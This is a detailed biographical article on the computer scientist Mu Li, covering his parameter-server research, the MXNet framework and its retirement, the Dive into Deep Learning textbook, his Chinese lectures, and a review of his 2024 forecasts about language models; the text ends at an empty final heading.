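# Mu Li (李沐): career, research, teaching and companies

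## Education and posts from Shanghai to Amazon

Mu Li (李沐) is a Chinese computer scientist who builds software for training machine-learning models on many computers at once. He helped create the parameter server, a design in which server machines store the numbers that make up a model while worker machines fetch them and send back updates. He also co-founded MXNet, a deep-learning framework that programmers use to define, train and run neural networks. In China he is at least as famous as a teacher. According to *大神李沐杀入世界模型* (2026), from the Chinese AI news outlet 新智元, many people in Chinese technical circles know him through *Dive into Deep Learning*, a textbook he co-wrote, and through Bilibili videos in which he goes through research papers. 机器之心's *刚刚，李沐加入Aimotion！出任联创兼CTO* (2026) reports that his technical talks routinely draw a million views or more. He co-founded Boson AI in 2023,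 and in November 2026 he took on a second post as co-founder and chief technology officer of Aimotion.

The best evidence for the years up to 2016 is a mirrored copy of Li's student homepage from Carnegie Mellon University (CMU) in Pittsburgh. It lists job titles and dates but doesn't describe the work, so it shows that he was at the search company Baidu in 2011, for example, but not what he built there. No comparable document covers his time at Amazon, so the dates for that period are inferred, mostly from Amazon's articles about the textbook.

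### Shanghai and Hong Kong

Li studied at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. The most explicit source for this is the people-search site Nyne, which is a weak source, but his teaching record is consistent with it. On his homepage, Li lists three project courses he taught as a lecturer for the ACM honours class, the university's selective computer science programme: compilers in spring 2007, operating systems that autumn and database systems in spring 2008. In the summer of 2007, he interned at Microsoft Research Asia in Beijing.

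Li wrote his first papers, on inferring people's mental states from measurements, with Bao-Liang Lu, a professor at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. One, from 2008, was on estimating how alert drivers were in a simulator. The other, from 2009, was on classifying emotions from EEG, the electrical activity recorded by electrodes on the scalp.

Li turned to large-scale problems as a research assistant at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology in 2009 and 2010. He began publishing there with James Kwok, a machine-learning researcher, and Lu remained a co-author. They worked mainly on kernel methods, which compare every training example with every other and record the similarities in an *n* × *n* table, *K*, where *n* is the number of examples. For a million examples, the table has a trillion entries and takes up about eight terabytes of memory. The Nyström method avoids storing the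 whole table by sampling *m* of its columns, *C*, and taking the small *m* × *m* block *W* where those columns cross the matching rows. It then approximates *K* as *C W*⁺ *C*ᵀ, where *W*⁺ is the pseudoinverse of *W*. With a thousand columns, *C* needs only about eight gigabytes. More columns give a better approximation, but the time needed to decompose *W* grows with the cube of *m*. *Making Large-Scale Nyström Approximation Possible* (2010), by Li, Kwok and Lu, replaced the exact decomposition with a faster randomised one.

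Li kept using this trick of working on a well-chosen sample of a matrix instead of the whole. In 2011 he and three co-authors applied column sampling to spectral clustering, a way of sorting data into groups. In 2013, by then at CMU, he published *Iterative Row Sampling* with the theorists Gary Miller and Richard Peng at FOCS, a leading conference in theoretical computer science. Both papers, like his later work, deal with problems where the obvious computation is too big to carry out, though neither involves a cluster of machines.

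### Baidu, Carnegie Mellon and the thesis

Li joined Baidu in 2011 as a "senior research and developer" and left in 2012. His title does not show which team he was on. *Distributed Hierarchical GPU Parameter Server for Massive Scale Deep Learning Ads Systems*, a paper by the Baidu researchers Zhao, Xie and colleagues, gives a short history of the company's models for predicting whether a user will click on an advertisement. Until 2009 these models ran on one machine. In 2010 Baidu moved to a distributed version with a parameter server, and in 2013 to deep neural networks. The inputs were vectors with around a hundred billion dimensions, nearly all of them zero for any one advertisement. If those dates are right, Baidu had a parameter server of some kind before Li arrived, although some articles credit the idea to him alone. Nothing in the dated record shows that he worked on Baidu's system.

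A model's parameters are the numbers that training adjusts. At each step, training computes a gradient, which measures how the model's error changes with a small change in each parameter, and then adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. Distributed machine learning trains one model on many machines at once, and those machines must exchange parameters and gradients as they go. *Strategies and Principles of Distributed Machine Learning on Big Data* (Xing, Ho and colleagues, 2015), another CMU paper of the time, describes models with millions to billions of parameters on clusters of tens to thousands of machines. At four bytes each, a billion parameters take up four gigabytes. A full gradient is the same size, so a hundred machines that each send one after every step send 400 gigabytes per step in total.

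Li took up this problem as a doctoral student at CMU. The earliest dated record of him there is from spring 2013, when he was a teaching assistant for the introductory machine-learning course, so he probably started in the second half of 2012, after leaving Baidu. His two advisers worked in the two fields the project needed. Alex Smola was a machine-learning researcher known for kernel methods, the subject of Li's Hong Kong papers, and David Andersen worked on computer systems and networks.

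In the summer of 2013 Li was an intern at Google Research. Smola worked at Google from 2012 to 2015, according to *Alex SMOLA* (2023), a speaker biography from the Singapore Conference on AI (SCAI). In 2014 Li returned to Baidu, this time as principal architect, a senior engineering title. He was still a PhD student, and the homepage lists both the Baidu post and the doctorate as current. His best-known papers on the parameter server also date from 2014.

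The thesis is called *Scaling Distributed Machine Learning with System and Algorithm Co-design*. Smola and Andersen sat on the committee with the machine-learning researchers Barnabás Póczos and Ruslan Salakhutdinov, and Jeff Dean, the Google engineer behind much of that company's large-scale computing. Dean's presence suggests that the work had an audience in industry, since Google was training models across thousands of machines by then. Li still listed the thesis as a draft when he posted slides from a 2016 conference, so he finished in 2016 at the earliest.

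"Co-design" in the title means that the same person designs the training method and the computer system together, so that each can make up for the other's limits. A listener's notes on Li's talk of the same title, *Scaling Distributed Machine Learning with System and Algorithm Co design*, list the obstacles he described. Machines pass data to one another about ten times more slowly than a processor reads its own memory, they lose around a millisecond each time they wait for each other, and jobs fail partway through. Li's systems for dealing with these problems were the parameter server and, for deep learning, MXNet. He also presented training methods that send less data and still provably converge. The listener also noted that the algorithm can be simpler when the system gives it enough support. One person's notes are weak evidence, but these match the mix of papers on the homepage.

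### Marianas Labs

Li probably worked at a start-up, Marianas Labs, between his thesis and Amazon. Nyne lists him as its co-founder and chief technology officer but gives no dates. According to SCAI's biography, which does not mention Li, Smola co-founded the company in 2015.

Li probably had a role at Marianas Labs, as the listing says. The listing agrees with better sources about his time at Baidu, Amazon and Boson AI, and his adviser co-founded Marianas Labs while Li was finishing his doctorate. Li's homepage, which includes papers from 2016, doesn't mention the company and still gives Baidu as his current employer, but he may not have kept the page up to date or used it for start-up news. His exact title still needs to be confirmed by a company filing or a statement from one of the founders.

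### Amazon

Li next worked for Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business. His homepage and the history of the deep-learning textbook he co-wrote suggest that he started there in 2016 or 2017. *Amazon scientists author popular deep-learning book*, an article on Amazon's research site, traces the book to a 2017 effort to teach programmers to use Gluon, a new interface for building machine-learning models. Zachary Lipton began the tutorials during an Amazon internship, and Li and Aston Zhang then expanded them.

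Sources give his title as either "principal scientist" or "senior principal scientist", and both are right, for different years. Amazon Science called him a principal scientist in that first article, which describes the book as two years' work and so dates from about 2019. It gave him the same title when it reported that the book's code had been added in versions for PyTorch and TensorFlow, two rival frameworks, and the Apache MXNet project's page for the book uses it too. *Dive into Deep Learning adds attention mechanism chapter*, also from Amazon Science, calls him a senior principal scientist, the next rank up. That article mentions the pandemic and GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI announced in mid-2020, so the promotion came in about 2020 or 2021. The higher title also appears in the publisher's author note for the printed textbook by Zhang, Lipton and colleagues, and in a 2026 Chinese-language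 article by 机器之心 (资深首席科学家).

At AWS, Li was again a colleague of his adviser, Smola, who was a vice president and distinguished scientist there. Yi Zhu, a researcher who later moved to Boson AI, writes on his *About me* page that he worked with both at Amazon AI.

Li's publications suggest how his job changed. In his record on the bibliographic database dblp, where he is listed as *Mu Li 0003*, he is never the first author after 2016. On many of the later papers he is the last author, a position machine-learning researchers usually give to the person who led the group. Around 2018 and 2019, he and his colleagues were making image-recognition networks more accurate and speeding them up on ordinary processors. By 2022 they were also writing about large language models (LLMs), neural networks that learn from large amounts of text to predict and produce language, and in particular about how to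 prompt them to reason step by step. He and Smola founded Boson AI the following year.

Li seems to have taught at two universities during his Amazon years. Nyne lists him, again without dates, as a visiting assistant professor at the University of California, Berkeley, and an adjunct lecturer at Stanford. *Dive into Deep Learning* (Zhang, Lipton and colleagues, 2019), which Li wrote with three others, links its code repository to a Berkeley statistics course, STAT 157, in spring 2019. This makes the Berkeley post believable but doesn't confirm his title. The evidence for Stanford is weaker. SCAI's biography lists Smola as adjunct faculty there in 2021, and Li may well have joined him, since the two have worked together in so many places. This is a guess, and Stanford's course catalogue would be the place to check it.

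### Other researchers called Mu Li

dblp lists at least seven computer scientists named Mu Li, so a search for Li's papers also turns up other people's. Two of the others are particularly easy to confuse with him. One worked at Microsoft Research Asia, where this Li was an intern in 2007. The other, who has a profile on the peer-review site OpenReview, teaches at the Harbin Institute of Technology in Shenzhen, took a doctorate at the Hong Kong Polytechnic University between 2015 and 2020, and works on image compression and computer vision. This Li also spent time in Hong Kong and has published on computer vision, so neither the city nor the field is enough to tell them apart.

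Databases get his publication record wrong. BibSLEIGH's *Mu Li* record lists a 2005 paper from CIKM, a conference on information management, alongside his 2010 Nyström paper and his 2014 parameter-server paper. The 2005 paper is three years older than anything on his own list, and its co-authors appear nowhere else in his work, so it almost certainly belongs to the Mu Li at Microsoft. dblp's record starts in 2014, so it omits everything from Shanghai and Hong Kong, as well as the FOCS paper. It may also include a paper that isn't his, a 2024 article in the journal *Applied Intelligence* on learning from data streams. Only one of its co-authors, Shuai Zhang, appears elsewhere in the record, and that name is common.

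For papers from 2014 on, the quickest check of authorship is his ORCID, a number that identifies one researcher across databases. The bibliography site CSAuthors lists his as 0000-0002-4433-2301. Co-authors are a better test for older papers and a useful second check for later ones. The names to look for are Lu or Kwok up to 2011, Smola or Andersen at CMU, and Smola, Aston Zhang or Yi Zhu at Amazon. Employer is less reliable, partly because records can be out of date. In September 2024, dblp still listed him at Amazon, a year after Boson AI was founded. The CSAuthors total of at least 67 papers between 2014 and 2025 also needs care, because it includes the doubtful 2024 article and omits his work from before 2014.

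## Research papers and software: the parameter server and MXNet

Li's best-known paper, written with Andersen and colleagues, is *Scaling Distributed Machine Learning with the Parameter Server*. It appeared in October 2014 at OSDI, a leading conference on operating systems, and described software for training one model on a thousand or more machines. MXNet followed in 2015 and used the same design to move data between machines.

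### How the parameter server works

Each server keeps its own portion of the parameters, and each worker has its own portion of the training data. In its simplest form, training repeats four steps:

1. Each worker computes a gradient from its own share of the data.
2. The workers push their gradients to the servers.
3. The servers add the gradients together and update the parameters.
4. The workers pull the new values and start again.

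The update in step 3 is

w(t+1) = w(t) − η(g(t) + ∂Ω(w(t)))

Here w(t) is the list of parameters at round t, and g(t) is the sum of the workers' gradients in that round. Ω is a penalty on complexity that discourages the model from memorising its training data, and ∂Ω(w(t)) is the penalty's gradient at the current parameters. The learning rate, η, sets the size of the step.

Suppose the model has a single parameter, w = 1.0, and two workers push gradients of 0.4 and 0.2. With η = 0.5 and no penalty term, the servers compute 1.0 − 0.5 × (0.4 + 0.2) = 0.7, and both workers pull 0.7 for the next round. One machine with all the data would get the same answer. Doing this becomes hard when there are billions of parameters and the machines run at different speeds and sometimes fail.

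Sending every parameter to every worker would overload the network. In advertising data, each example involves only a few of the model's features, so a worker needs the parameter for a word only if that word appears in its share of the ads. Li and colleagues found that with 100 workers, each one needed 7.8% of the parameters on average, and with 10,000 workers, only 0.15%. So 100 workers together fetch about eight copies of the model and 10,000 workers about fifteen, instead of 100 and 10,000. Most neural networks of the time could not make this saving, because every example used nearly every parameter and each worker needed the whole model.

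Workers also lose time waiting for each other. The parameter server lets the programmer set a maximum delay, τ. A worker can then start a new round with slightly old parameters, as long as all rounds more than τ steps back have finished. At τ = 0 the rounds run in strict order, and an infinite τ removes all waiting. Old parameters make the gradients less useful, so training needs more rounds. In the advertising experiment, workers were idle half the time at τ = 0 and 1.7% of the time at τ = 16, but computing time rose steadily with the delay, and the best trade-off was τ = 8.

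Failures matter because long jobs on shared clusters often don't finish. In three months of logs from one company's cluster, 7.8% of jobs of about 100 machine-hours failed, compared with 13.7% of those of about 1,000 and 24.7% of those of about 10,000, though the last figure is based on only 19 failures among 77 jobs. Most jobs that failed had been displaced by other work or had lost machines. The parameter server therefore keeps copies of each server's parameters on other servers, which can take over without restarting the job. When Li and colleagues deliberately stopped a server during a test that counted web-page views, the system recovered in 0.8 seconds.

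### The advertising experiment

In their main experiment, Li and colleagues used sparse logistic regression to predict whether people would click on ads. This method scores each ad with a weighted sum of its features and pushes most of the weights to zero. The 636 terabytes of data contained 170 billion examples and 65 billion distinct features. The team ran the job on 1,000 machines with 16 processor cores each, using 800 as workers and 200 as servers, while the cluster also handled unrelated work. At eight bytes per parameter, the full model would take up 520 gigabytes, more than the 192 gigabytes of memory on each machine.

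The training method extended the four steps above by updating one block of parameters at a time and having workers hold back gradients that were unlikely to change the model. This filter removed more than 93% of the features from the traffic.

The two baselines, Systems A and B, came from an unnamed large internet company. In *Scaling Distributed Machine Learning*, the slides for the conference talk, Li describes both as production systems.

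| System | Training method | Lines of code | Time workers spent idle |
|---|---|---|---|
| System A | L-BFGS, a standard method that approximates second derivatives | 10,000 | 32% |
| System B | Block proximal gradient | 30,000 | 53% |
| Parameter server | Block proximal gradient with bounded delay and filtering | 300 | Under 2% |

System B beat System A because it had a better algorithm. The parameter server used the same basic algorithm as System B but reached the same error in about half the time, so most of the gain must have come from less communication and less waiting. It did slightly more computation than System B, partly because its delayed updates needed more rounds.

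The comparison of code size overstates the reduction. The 300 lines cover only this one task and rely on a framework for most of the functionality, while System B was a special-purpose system that had no such framework. Saving programmers that work is useful, but the total amount of code didn't fall a hundredfold.

The speed comparison is good evidence, since a co-author had built System B and presumably knew how to run it well. But outsiders could not repeat the comparison because the data and both baselines were private. Li and his colleagues knew of no open-source system that could run sparse logistic regression at this scale.

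They ran a second large test, sorting users by interest based on the websites those users clicked on. Using six times as many machines (6,000 instead of 1,000) made training about four times faster. A companion paper, *Communication Efficient Distributed Machine Learning with the Parameter Server* (Li, Andersen and colleagues, 2014), added a training algorithm with a convergence guarantee for a harder class of problems and included one test on graphics processors (GPUs).

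### Earlier systems and Langford's objections

Li and his co-authors called their 2014 parameter server the third generation. They traced the first to a 2010 paper by his adviser Smola and Shravan Narayanamurthy, who adapted memcached, a general-purpose data store, to synchronise machines. The second generation used dedicated servers but was designed for particular applications. It included YahooLDA, which finds topics in documents, Google's DistBelief, which trained neural networks, and the system in a 2013 workshop paper by Li himself. Petuum, another project of the time, was a first step towards a general platform and already limited how far workers could fall behind. The 2014 system's main additions were a choice of consistency rules, continuous recovery from failures and an interface that suited many algorithms.

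The machine-learning researcher John Langford doubted that the parameter server approach was worth the effort. In a blog post from about 2014, *Allreduce (or MPI) vs. Parameter server approaches*, he preferred allreduce, an operation that adds up numbers from every machine and gives each machine the total. A programmer can write ordinary sequential code and call allreduce where the machines need to combine results.

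Langford objected that parameter servers need nondeterminism to run fast. If updates arrive in a different order each time, the same program can give different results, which makes mistakes hard to track down. He reported that Léon Bottou thought reproducibility was worth running at half the speed, and Langford himself would have accepted a somewhat larger slowdown. He also objected to the inefficiency of parameter servers, and was surprised that a single GPU could compete with mature ones on computationally intensive tasks.

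The measurements in the 2014 paper partly support him on nondeterminism. With τ = 0, the parameter server gives the same results as a program on one machine, but workers sit idle half the time. By Bottou's rule of thumb, that much idle time could be acceptable.

The efficiency objection does not apply well to the advertising problem. Langford's example GPU had 12 gigabytes of memory, far too little for 65 billion parameters, and he also named models too big for memory as a weakness of allreduce. He accepted that parameter servers could help when the work cannot be divided evenly in advance, though he thought data centres would increasingly avoid that problem.

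For neural networks that fit on each machine, Langford's side of the argument has held up better. *PHub*, Luo's slides on distributed training, identified the network as the bottleneck when eight workers trained through MXNet with central parameter servers. For the most demanding models, the servers would have needed more than 1,000 gigabits per second to keep up, while cloud networks offered 10 to 25. MXNet later supported Horovod, an allreduce library, alongside parameter servers. But Baidu later built a parameter server out of GPUs for its very sparse advertising models, so the better design probably depends on the model.

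### MXNet

Li's next big project, MXNet, grew out of three earlier deep-learning systems, cxxnet, Minerva and Purine2, whose developers decided to work together. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, dates the code repository to 30 April 2015. Later that year, Chen, Li and colleagues (2015) presented the framework in *MXNet*, a paper at a workshop of the NIPS machine-learning conference. The paper has ten authors, and Li is the corresponding author.

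MXNet combined imperative and declarative programming. Given the instruction a = b + 1, an imperative program calculates *a* immediately, while a declarative program first records that *a* depends on *b* and does the calculation later. Imperative code is easier to write and debug, but declarative code gives the framework the whole calculation in advance, so it can skip unnecessary steps, merge others and plan its use of memory. Among the rivals that Chen and colleagues compared with MXNet, Torch7 offered only the imperative style, while Caffe, Theano and TensorFlow offered only the declarative one. An MXNet programmer could define a network declaratively and then adjust its parameters with a line of imperative code.

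The two styles work together because both send their operations to one scheduler. Each operation comes with a list of the data it will read or change. The scheduler uses these lists to run an operation that computes a gradient before one that uses it to adjust the parameters, and to run unrelated operations at the same time on other hardware. Unlike most similar schedulers of the time, MXNet's tracked changes to existing data, so MXNet could overwrite old parameters instead of making a new copy at every step.

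To train on several devices, MXNet reused the parameter server in a component called KVStore, with the same push and pull operations. KVStore first adds up the gradients from the GPUs inside each machine, then sends the sum over the network. With four GPUs per machine, that can cut outgoing gradient traffic to a quarter. The 2015 version offered strict order or no limit on delay, but not the bounded delay that had worked best in the advertising experiment.

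Chen and colleagues also reduced the memory needed for intermediate results. MXNet reuses memory once no later step needs its contents, and lets two steps share memory if they can't run at the same time. Together these methods halved the memory needed for those results in training and cut it to a quarter in prediction. On a single GPU, MXNet ran about as fast as Torch7 and Caffe. TensorFlow took twice as long, possibly because it used an older version of Nvidia's software.

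The multi-machine test used ten Amazon cloud machines with four GPUs each. Chen and colleagues trained GoogLeNet, an image-recognition network, on 1.3 million images. One pass through the data took about 14,000 seconds on one machine and 1,400 seconds on ten. They called the speedup "super-linear", meaning more than tenfold on ten machines, but these rounded times show a linear, tenfold one.

The claim also depends on how quickly the model improved. Per pass, the ten-machine run learned more slowly than the single machine at first, but it was ahead after ten passes. Ten machines could therefore reach a given accuracy late in training more than ten times as fast as one.

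This part of the evidence is weaker, because the two runs differed in more than the number of machines. Each GPU processed 36 images at a time, so if the machines updated in step, each update used 1,440 images with ten machines and 144 with one, while the learning rate stayed the same. A single machine with better settings might have done just as well per pass over the data. The test shows that MXNet could spread the work over ten machines with little loss, which was a good result in 2015. It doesn't show that adding machines gives a more than proportional gain.

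### Amazon, Apache and the end of MXNet

DMLC, an open-source group that Li co-founded, hosted MXNet in its first years. DMLC described its contributors as researchers, doctoral students and data scientists who wanted to make large-scale machine learning widely available. Minjie Wang, one of MXNet's ten authors, also calls himself a co-founder of DMLC on his homepage. The group's other projects included XGBoost, a popular library for decision-tree models, and ps-lite, a small parameter server. It also maintained Rabit, an allreduce library, so it did not rely on the parameter server alone.

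Amazon adopted MXNet on 22 November 2016, according to Darrow's *Amazon Has Chosen This Framework to Guide Deep Learning Strategy* (2016). In the announcement, AWS's *MXNet* (2016), Amazon's chief technology officer, Werner Vogels, gave three criteria for choosing a framework: how well it scales across GPUs, how easily developers can program it, and how many kinds of device it runs on. His main evidence was a test on an image-recognition network. MXNet had the highest throughput of the frameworks Amazon tried and a scaling efficiency of 85%, meaning that ten GPUs do as much work as 8.5 would with perfect scaling. Amazon promised code, documentation and investment, and said it would keep supporting rival frameworks.

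Amazon's choice of MXNet may have surprised people because TensorFlow, Theano, Torch and Caffe were all better known, according to TechCentral.ie's *Amazon selects MXNet for deep learning* (2016). TechCentral.ie also suggested that Amazon might have had other motives. Amazon ran the tests itself on its own cloud, so its figures help explain its decision but are weaker evidence of which framework was best.

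Wood reported in *Excited about MXNet joining Apache!* that Amazon's team then proposed MXNet to the Apache Software Foundation, a non-profit that oversees open-source projects. MXNet entered Apache's incubator, a trial stage for new projects, on 23 January 2017. It stayed there until 21 September 2022, according to the foundation's *MXNet Project Incubation Status*.

By then the MXNet project was close to ending. Board minutes in the Apache Software Foundation's *MXNet* record show that work on it fell quickly. In November 2022 the project reported 193 code changes by 15 people in the past quarter, and was still preparing version 2.0. In March 2023 it reported 30 changes by five people, and explained that "the main contributing groups gradually disengaged". It did not name the groups, but Amazon, which had put a large team on MXNet, was very likely one of them. On 20 September 2023, a day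 short of a year after MXNet left the incubator, the board voted unanimously to end the project "due to inactivity".

Sheng Zha, who chaired the project, had asked the community in June what to do next. He wrote, as szha (2023), that development had mostly stopped since late 2022 and that MXNet's position was too weak given what other open-source frameworks offered. One user replied that MXNet could fit models into GPU memory that PyTorch and TensorFlow could not, and regretted that large organisations didn't support it. If that user's experience was typical, MXNet did not lack technical efficiency.

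PyTorch became the standard instead. In *Leaving Meta and PyTorch* (2025), Soumith Chintala, who led PyTorch for almost eight years, put its adoption in AI at more than 90%. He had an obvious interest in a high number and did not explain how he got it, but MXNet's own maintainers agreed that they had lost ground.

MXNet's code repository became read-only on 17 November 2023. The Apache Software Foundation finished moving the project to the Attic, its archive for retired software, in February 2024, according to its *Apache MXNet* page. Amazon now tells customers in its AWS documentation, *Apache MXNet*, that the framework has reached end of life. EMR 7.2.0 is the last version of Amazon's data-processing service to include it.

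### Li's share of the joint work

Li's joint papers rarely show which ideas or code were his, but the evidence is strongest for the 2014 parameter server. He is the first of the paper's nine authors, a position computer scientists usually give to the person who did most of the work, and only his name is on the slides for the talk. He probably led the project, though the paper doesn't describe each author's contribution.

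Li's contribution to MXNet is harder to judge. The paper lists its authors alphabetically by surname, so Li's second place doesn't indicate how much he contributed. His role as corresponding author suggests that he helped to coordinate the paper. In Amazon's announcement, the dean of computer science at CMU called MXNet "born and bred here at CMU", but the paper's ten authors listed ten different institutions and companies. Many other people soon contributed to the software. Ecosyste.ms counts 10,436 code changes by 999 people, and its figures imply that the most active person made only about 5% of them. Apache still listed Li among the 51 members of the project's management committee in 2022, which shows his standing in the project but not how active he was by then. A count of his own changes in the repository would give a better idea of his share of the code, though not of the design.

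### Later research at Amazon

Li's group at Amazon studied chain-of-thought prompting, which gets a language model to reason step by step. dblp lists *Automatic Chain of Thought Prompting in Large Language Models*, on producing worked examples for such prompts automatically, among his 2023 papers. *Multimodal Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2023), by Zhuosheng Zhang, Aston Zhang, Li and three others, extended the method to questions with pictures. Small models often invented details when they reasoned from the text alone, and then gave wrong answers. The researchers therefore trained one model to write its reasoning from both the text and the picture, and another to answer using that reasoning. Their system, with fewer than a billion parameters, scored above 90% on ScienceQA, a set of school science questions. GPT-3.5, a much larger OpenAI model, had scored about 75%. The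 smaller system had the advantage of training on questions from the same set and using the pictures directly, while GPT-3.5 had only a few examples and text captions.

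## Teaching, essays and public statements about AI

Li has probably reached more people through teaching than through software. In March 2026, the Chinese edition of his textbook had 76,500 stars on GitHub, while MXNet had 20,800. Stars are bookmarks, so these figures measure interest rather than readership. Chinese programmers call him 沐神, roughly "Mu the god", and 机器之心 wrote in 2026 that few of his peers had as much influence among developers in China.

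### The textbook

Li wrote *Dive into Deep Learning* (《动手学深度学习》) with Aston Zhang, Zachary Lipton and Alex Smola. Its sections are Jupyter notebooks, documents that mix text, equations and code. Readers can edit a line of code, rerun it and see how the result changes.

The chapter on linear regression shows how this works. The model predicts a number ŷ from inputs **x** with the formula

ŷ = **w**ᵀ**x** + b

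where the weights **w** and the offset b are the parameters. For a true value y, the error is ½(ŷ − y)², so its gradient with respect to **w** is (ŷ − y)**x**. The code first makes up 1,000 examples using weights of 2 and −3.4 and an offset of 4.2, with a little random noise. It then trains a model that starts without those numbers. Because readers know the right answer, they can check that training recovers it. They write the whole procedure themselves first, and in the next section they do the same job in a few lines with a framework's ready-made parts.

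The book's first edition used only MXNet. The authors later added PyTorch and TensorFlow, then JAX in the English online edition and Baidu's PaddlePaddle in the Chinese one. Readers choose a framework from tabs above the code, and the explanations and equations stay largely the same. The book probably outlasted MXNet because students could learn from it without ever having used Li's framework.

According to the project's own count on GitHub, it reaches 500 universities in 70 countries, including Stanford, MIT, Harvard and Cambridge. The count doesn't separate courses that follow the book from courses that only recommend it. The English edition had 28,500 GitHub stars in March 2026, a little over a third as many as the Chinese edition. Many sections of the book link to an online discussion, and readers were still posting in some of these in late 2025.

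### Lectures and paper readings

Li taught the material live in Chinese in 2017, using MXNet's Gluon interface, and again in 2021, using PyTorch. In the second course, which is better known, he goes through the book's notebooks on screen, explains the equations, runs the code and answers viewers' questions. The recordings are free on Bilibili, a Chinese video site. He also recorded Chinese lectures for *Practical Machine Learning*, a Stanford course he taught with Smola and Qingqing Huang in autumn 2021. This course is better evidence that he taught at Stanford than the undated listing on Nyne.

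His paper-reading series began the same year. It covers classic and new deep-learning papers, paragraph by paragraph, and his colleague Yi Zhu recorded some episodes. The series' repository had 33,426 stars by June 2026, according to SourcePulse's *paper-reading by mli*.

In the opening episode, Li recommends reading a paper up to three times. On the first pass, the reader looks at the title, abstract and conclusion, glances at the figures, and decides whether to go on. The second pass covers the whole paper but skips proofs and fine detail. On the third, the reader tries to understand every sentence and asks how they would have done the work themselves. Most papers aren't worth a third pass, so the method also saves time.

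The episode on *Attention Is All You Need*, the 2017 Google paper that introduced the Transformer, takes nearly an hour and a half. The Transformer is the network design behind modern language models. Li starts with the title, authors and abstract, jumps to the conclusion, and then works through the rest in order. The central equation is

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

Each word has a query, a key and a value, which are lists of numbers that form the rows of Q, K and V. Multiplying one word's query by another word's key gives a score for how relevant the second word is to the first. Softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to one, and the output is the weighted average of the values. For example, scaled scores of 2 and 0 become weights of about 0.88 and 0.12. The formula divides the scores by √d, where d is the length of a key, because long lists tend to produce large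 scores. Without this division, softmax would give nearly all the weight to one word, and the gradients would become too small for training to work well.

Li also explains background that a newcomer would struggle to work out from the paper, such as why the Transformer uses layer normalisation, which the paper mentions only briefly. Layer normalisation rescales the numbers within each example, while batch normalisation, which image networks usually used, rescales each feature across a batch of examples. Li explains that sentences vary in length, so averages across a batch can fluctuate, while averages within one example are steadier.

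Li also published AutoCut, a tool for editing videos in a text editor. It transcribes a recording, lets the user mark the sentences to keep, and cuts the video to match. The project had 7,600 GitHub stars in March 2026.

### Essays on research and work

Li has written about his career in three widely read Chinese essays. 博士这五年 ("These five years of the PhD") covers his doctorate at CMU, and 工作五年反思 ("Reflections on five years of work") covers his time at Amazon. 创业一年，人间三年 (roughly, "One year in a start-up is like three in ordinary life"), from August 2024, is about Boson AI's first year, including raising money, getting GPUs and finding customers.

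The essays are good evidence of what Li thinks mattered in his career, but weaker evidence of what his colleagues contributed, because he wrote them alone and with hindsight. The last one also introduced his company to possible customers and recruits.

### The 2024 talk in Shanghai

Li gave his fullest account of language models in August 2024, in a talk at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, where he had studied. He described training as using computing power and an algorithm to press data into a model. He said that when the model is given something new, it finds similar material in what it has absorbed and adapts it.

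On computing, Li first discussed the slow network between machines that train a model together, a problem from his thesis. He also thought memory, more than processing speed, would limit the size of models. At two bytes per parameter, a model with 500 billion parameters takes up a terabyte, so it needs at least six chips with 192 gigabytes of memory each, even before counting intermediate results.

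Li also complained about the price of Nvidia's chips, which he said could make up half of a start-up's costs. He thought building a data centre saved little, because most of the money still went to Nvidia. As a founder who had to buy or rent those chips, he had a direct interest in their price.

Li said that data sets a model's upper limit and algorithms set its lower limit. A better algorithm gets more out of the same data, but it can't supply knowledge that the data lacks. He thought that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had done well because it had put so much money and effort into data. He also warned his audience not to treat language models as magic. He argued that they were still machine learning on a larger scale, and were far from general intelligence because they learned by being crammed with material and couldn't yet teach themselves.

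Li gave language models 80 to 85 marks out of 100, audio models 70 to 80 and video models about 50. He expected the different types to merge, since text holds a great deal of knowledge and lets people control the other types in plain language. He gave speech as an example. Older voice assistants turned speech into text, passed the text to a language model and turned the answer back into speech, which took about a second and lost the speaker's tone. A single model could keep the tone and answer in about 300 milliseconds. The argument is technically sound, but Li's company was also working on voice products.

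He divided AI applications into office jobs that mainly involve language, technical jobs such as programming, and manual jobs. He thought models could already do most of what an office worker does in an hour but were unlikely to replace programmers soon. He expected manual work to take longest, because robots need data from the physical world and companies can't collect much of it until robots are in use. He thought this would take at least five years, with exceptions such as self-driving cars.

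Li had also changed his mind about specialised models. He now thought that no model could be purely specialised, because even one built for a narrow field needs good general abilities. A model that plays a character in a game, for instance, still has to follow instructions and reason about what the player says. He added that companies often struggle to tell whether such a model has improved. An answer can be correct but illogical, or logical but in the wrong style, and automatic tests miss many of these faults because language is ambiguous.

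The second half of the talk was career advice. He joked that he had gone through life clocking in at one institution after another. He compared the demands of employment, a doctorate and a start-up, and advised students to regularly review their motives, goals and working methods.

### How his forecasts have turned out

**Training data.** Li thought 10 to 50 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) was about enough for a model's main training run, because the remaining text was less varied or of lower quality. The next year's open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, fit this estimate well. DeepSeek-V3 used 14.8 trillion tokens and Alibaba's Qwen3 about 36 trillion. Leading American companies rarely publish how many tokens they use, so the forecast is hard to check for the strongest models.

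**Model size.** He expected mainstream models to have an effective size of 100 to 500 billion parameters. Bigger ones could be trained, he said, but were too hard to run for large numbers of users. For "mixture of experts" models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, he counted only the parameters in use. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion per token, and Moonshot's Kimi K2, from 2025, has a trillion and uses 32 billion. He was right that the cost of running models would limit their effective size, but his range was much too high for these models.

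Li feared that chips would be stuck at around 200 gigabytes of memory for several years, but within about a year Nvidia released a version of its Blackwell chip with 288 gigabytes.

**Office work and programming.** This forecast has held up worst, as Li seems to have underestimated how quickly AI would take on programming compared with other office jobs. Coding agents can now plan, write and test whole programs with little help, far more than the copying and adapting of code he described in 2024. AI has not clearly advanced faster in language-based office work. In November 2026 新智元 reported that most AI used in selling cars still answered one question at a time, without working out why a customer was hesitating. The report was about Aimotion, which sells a remedy for this problem, so it may exaggerate existing tools' flaws.

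His forecast for manual work runs until at least 2029, so it is too early to judge.

### Statements since the talk

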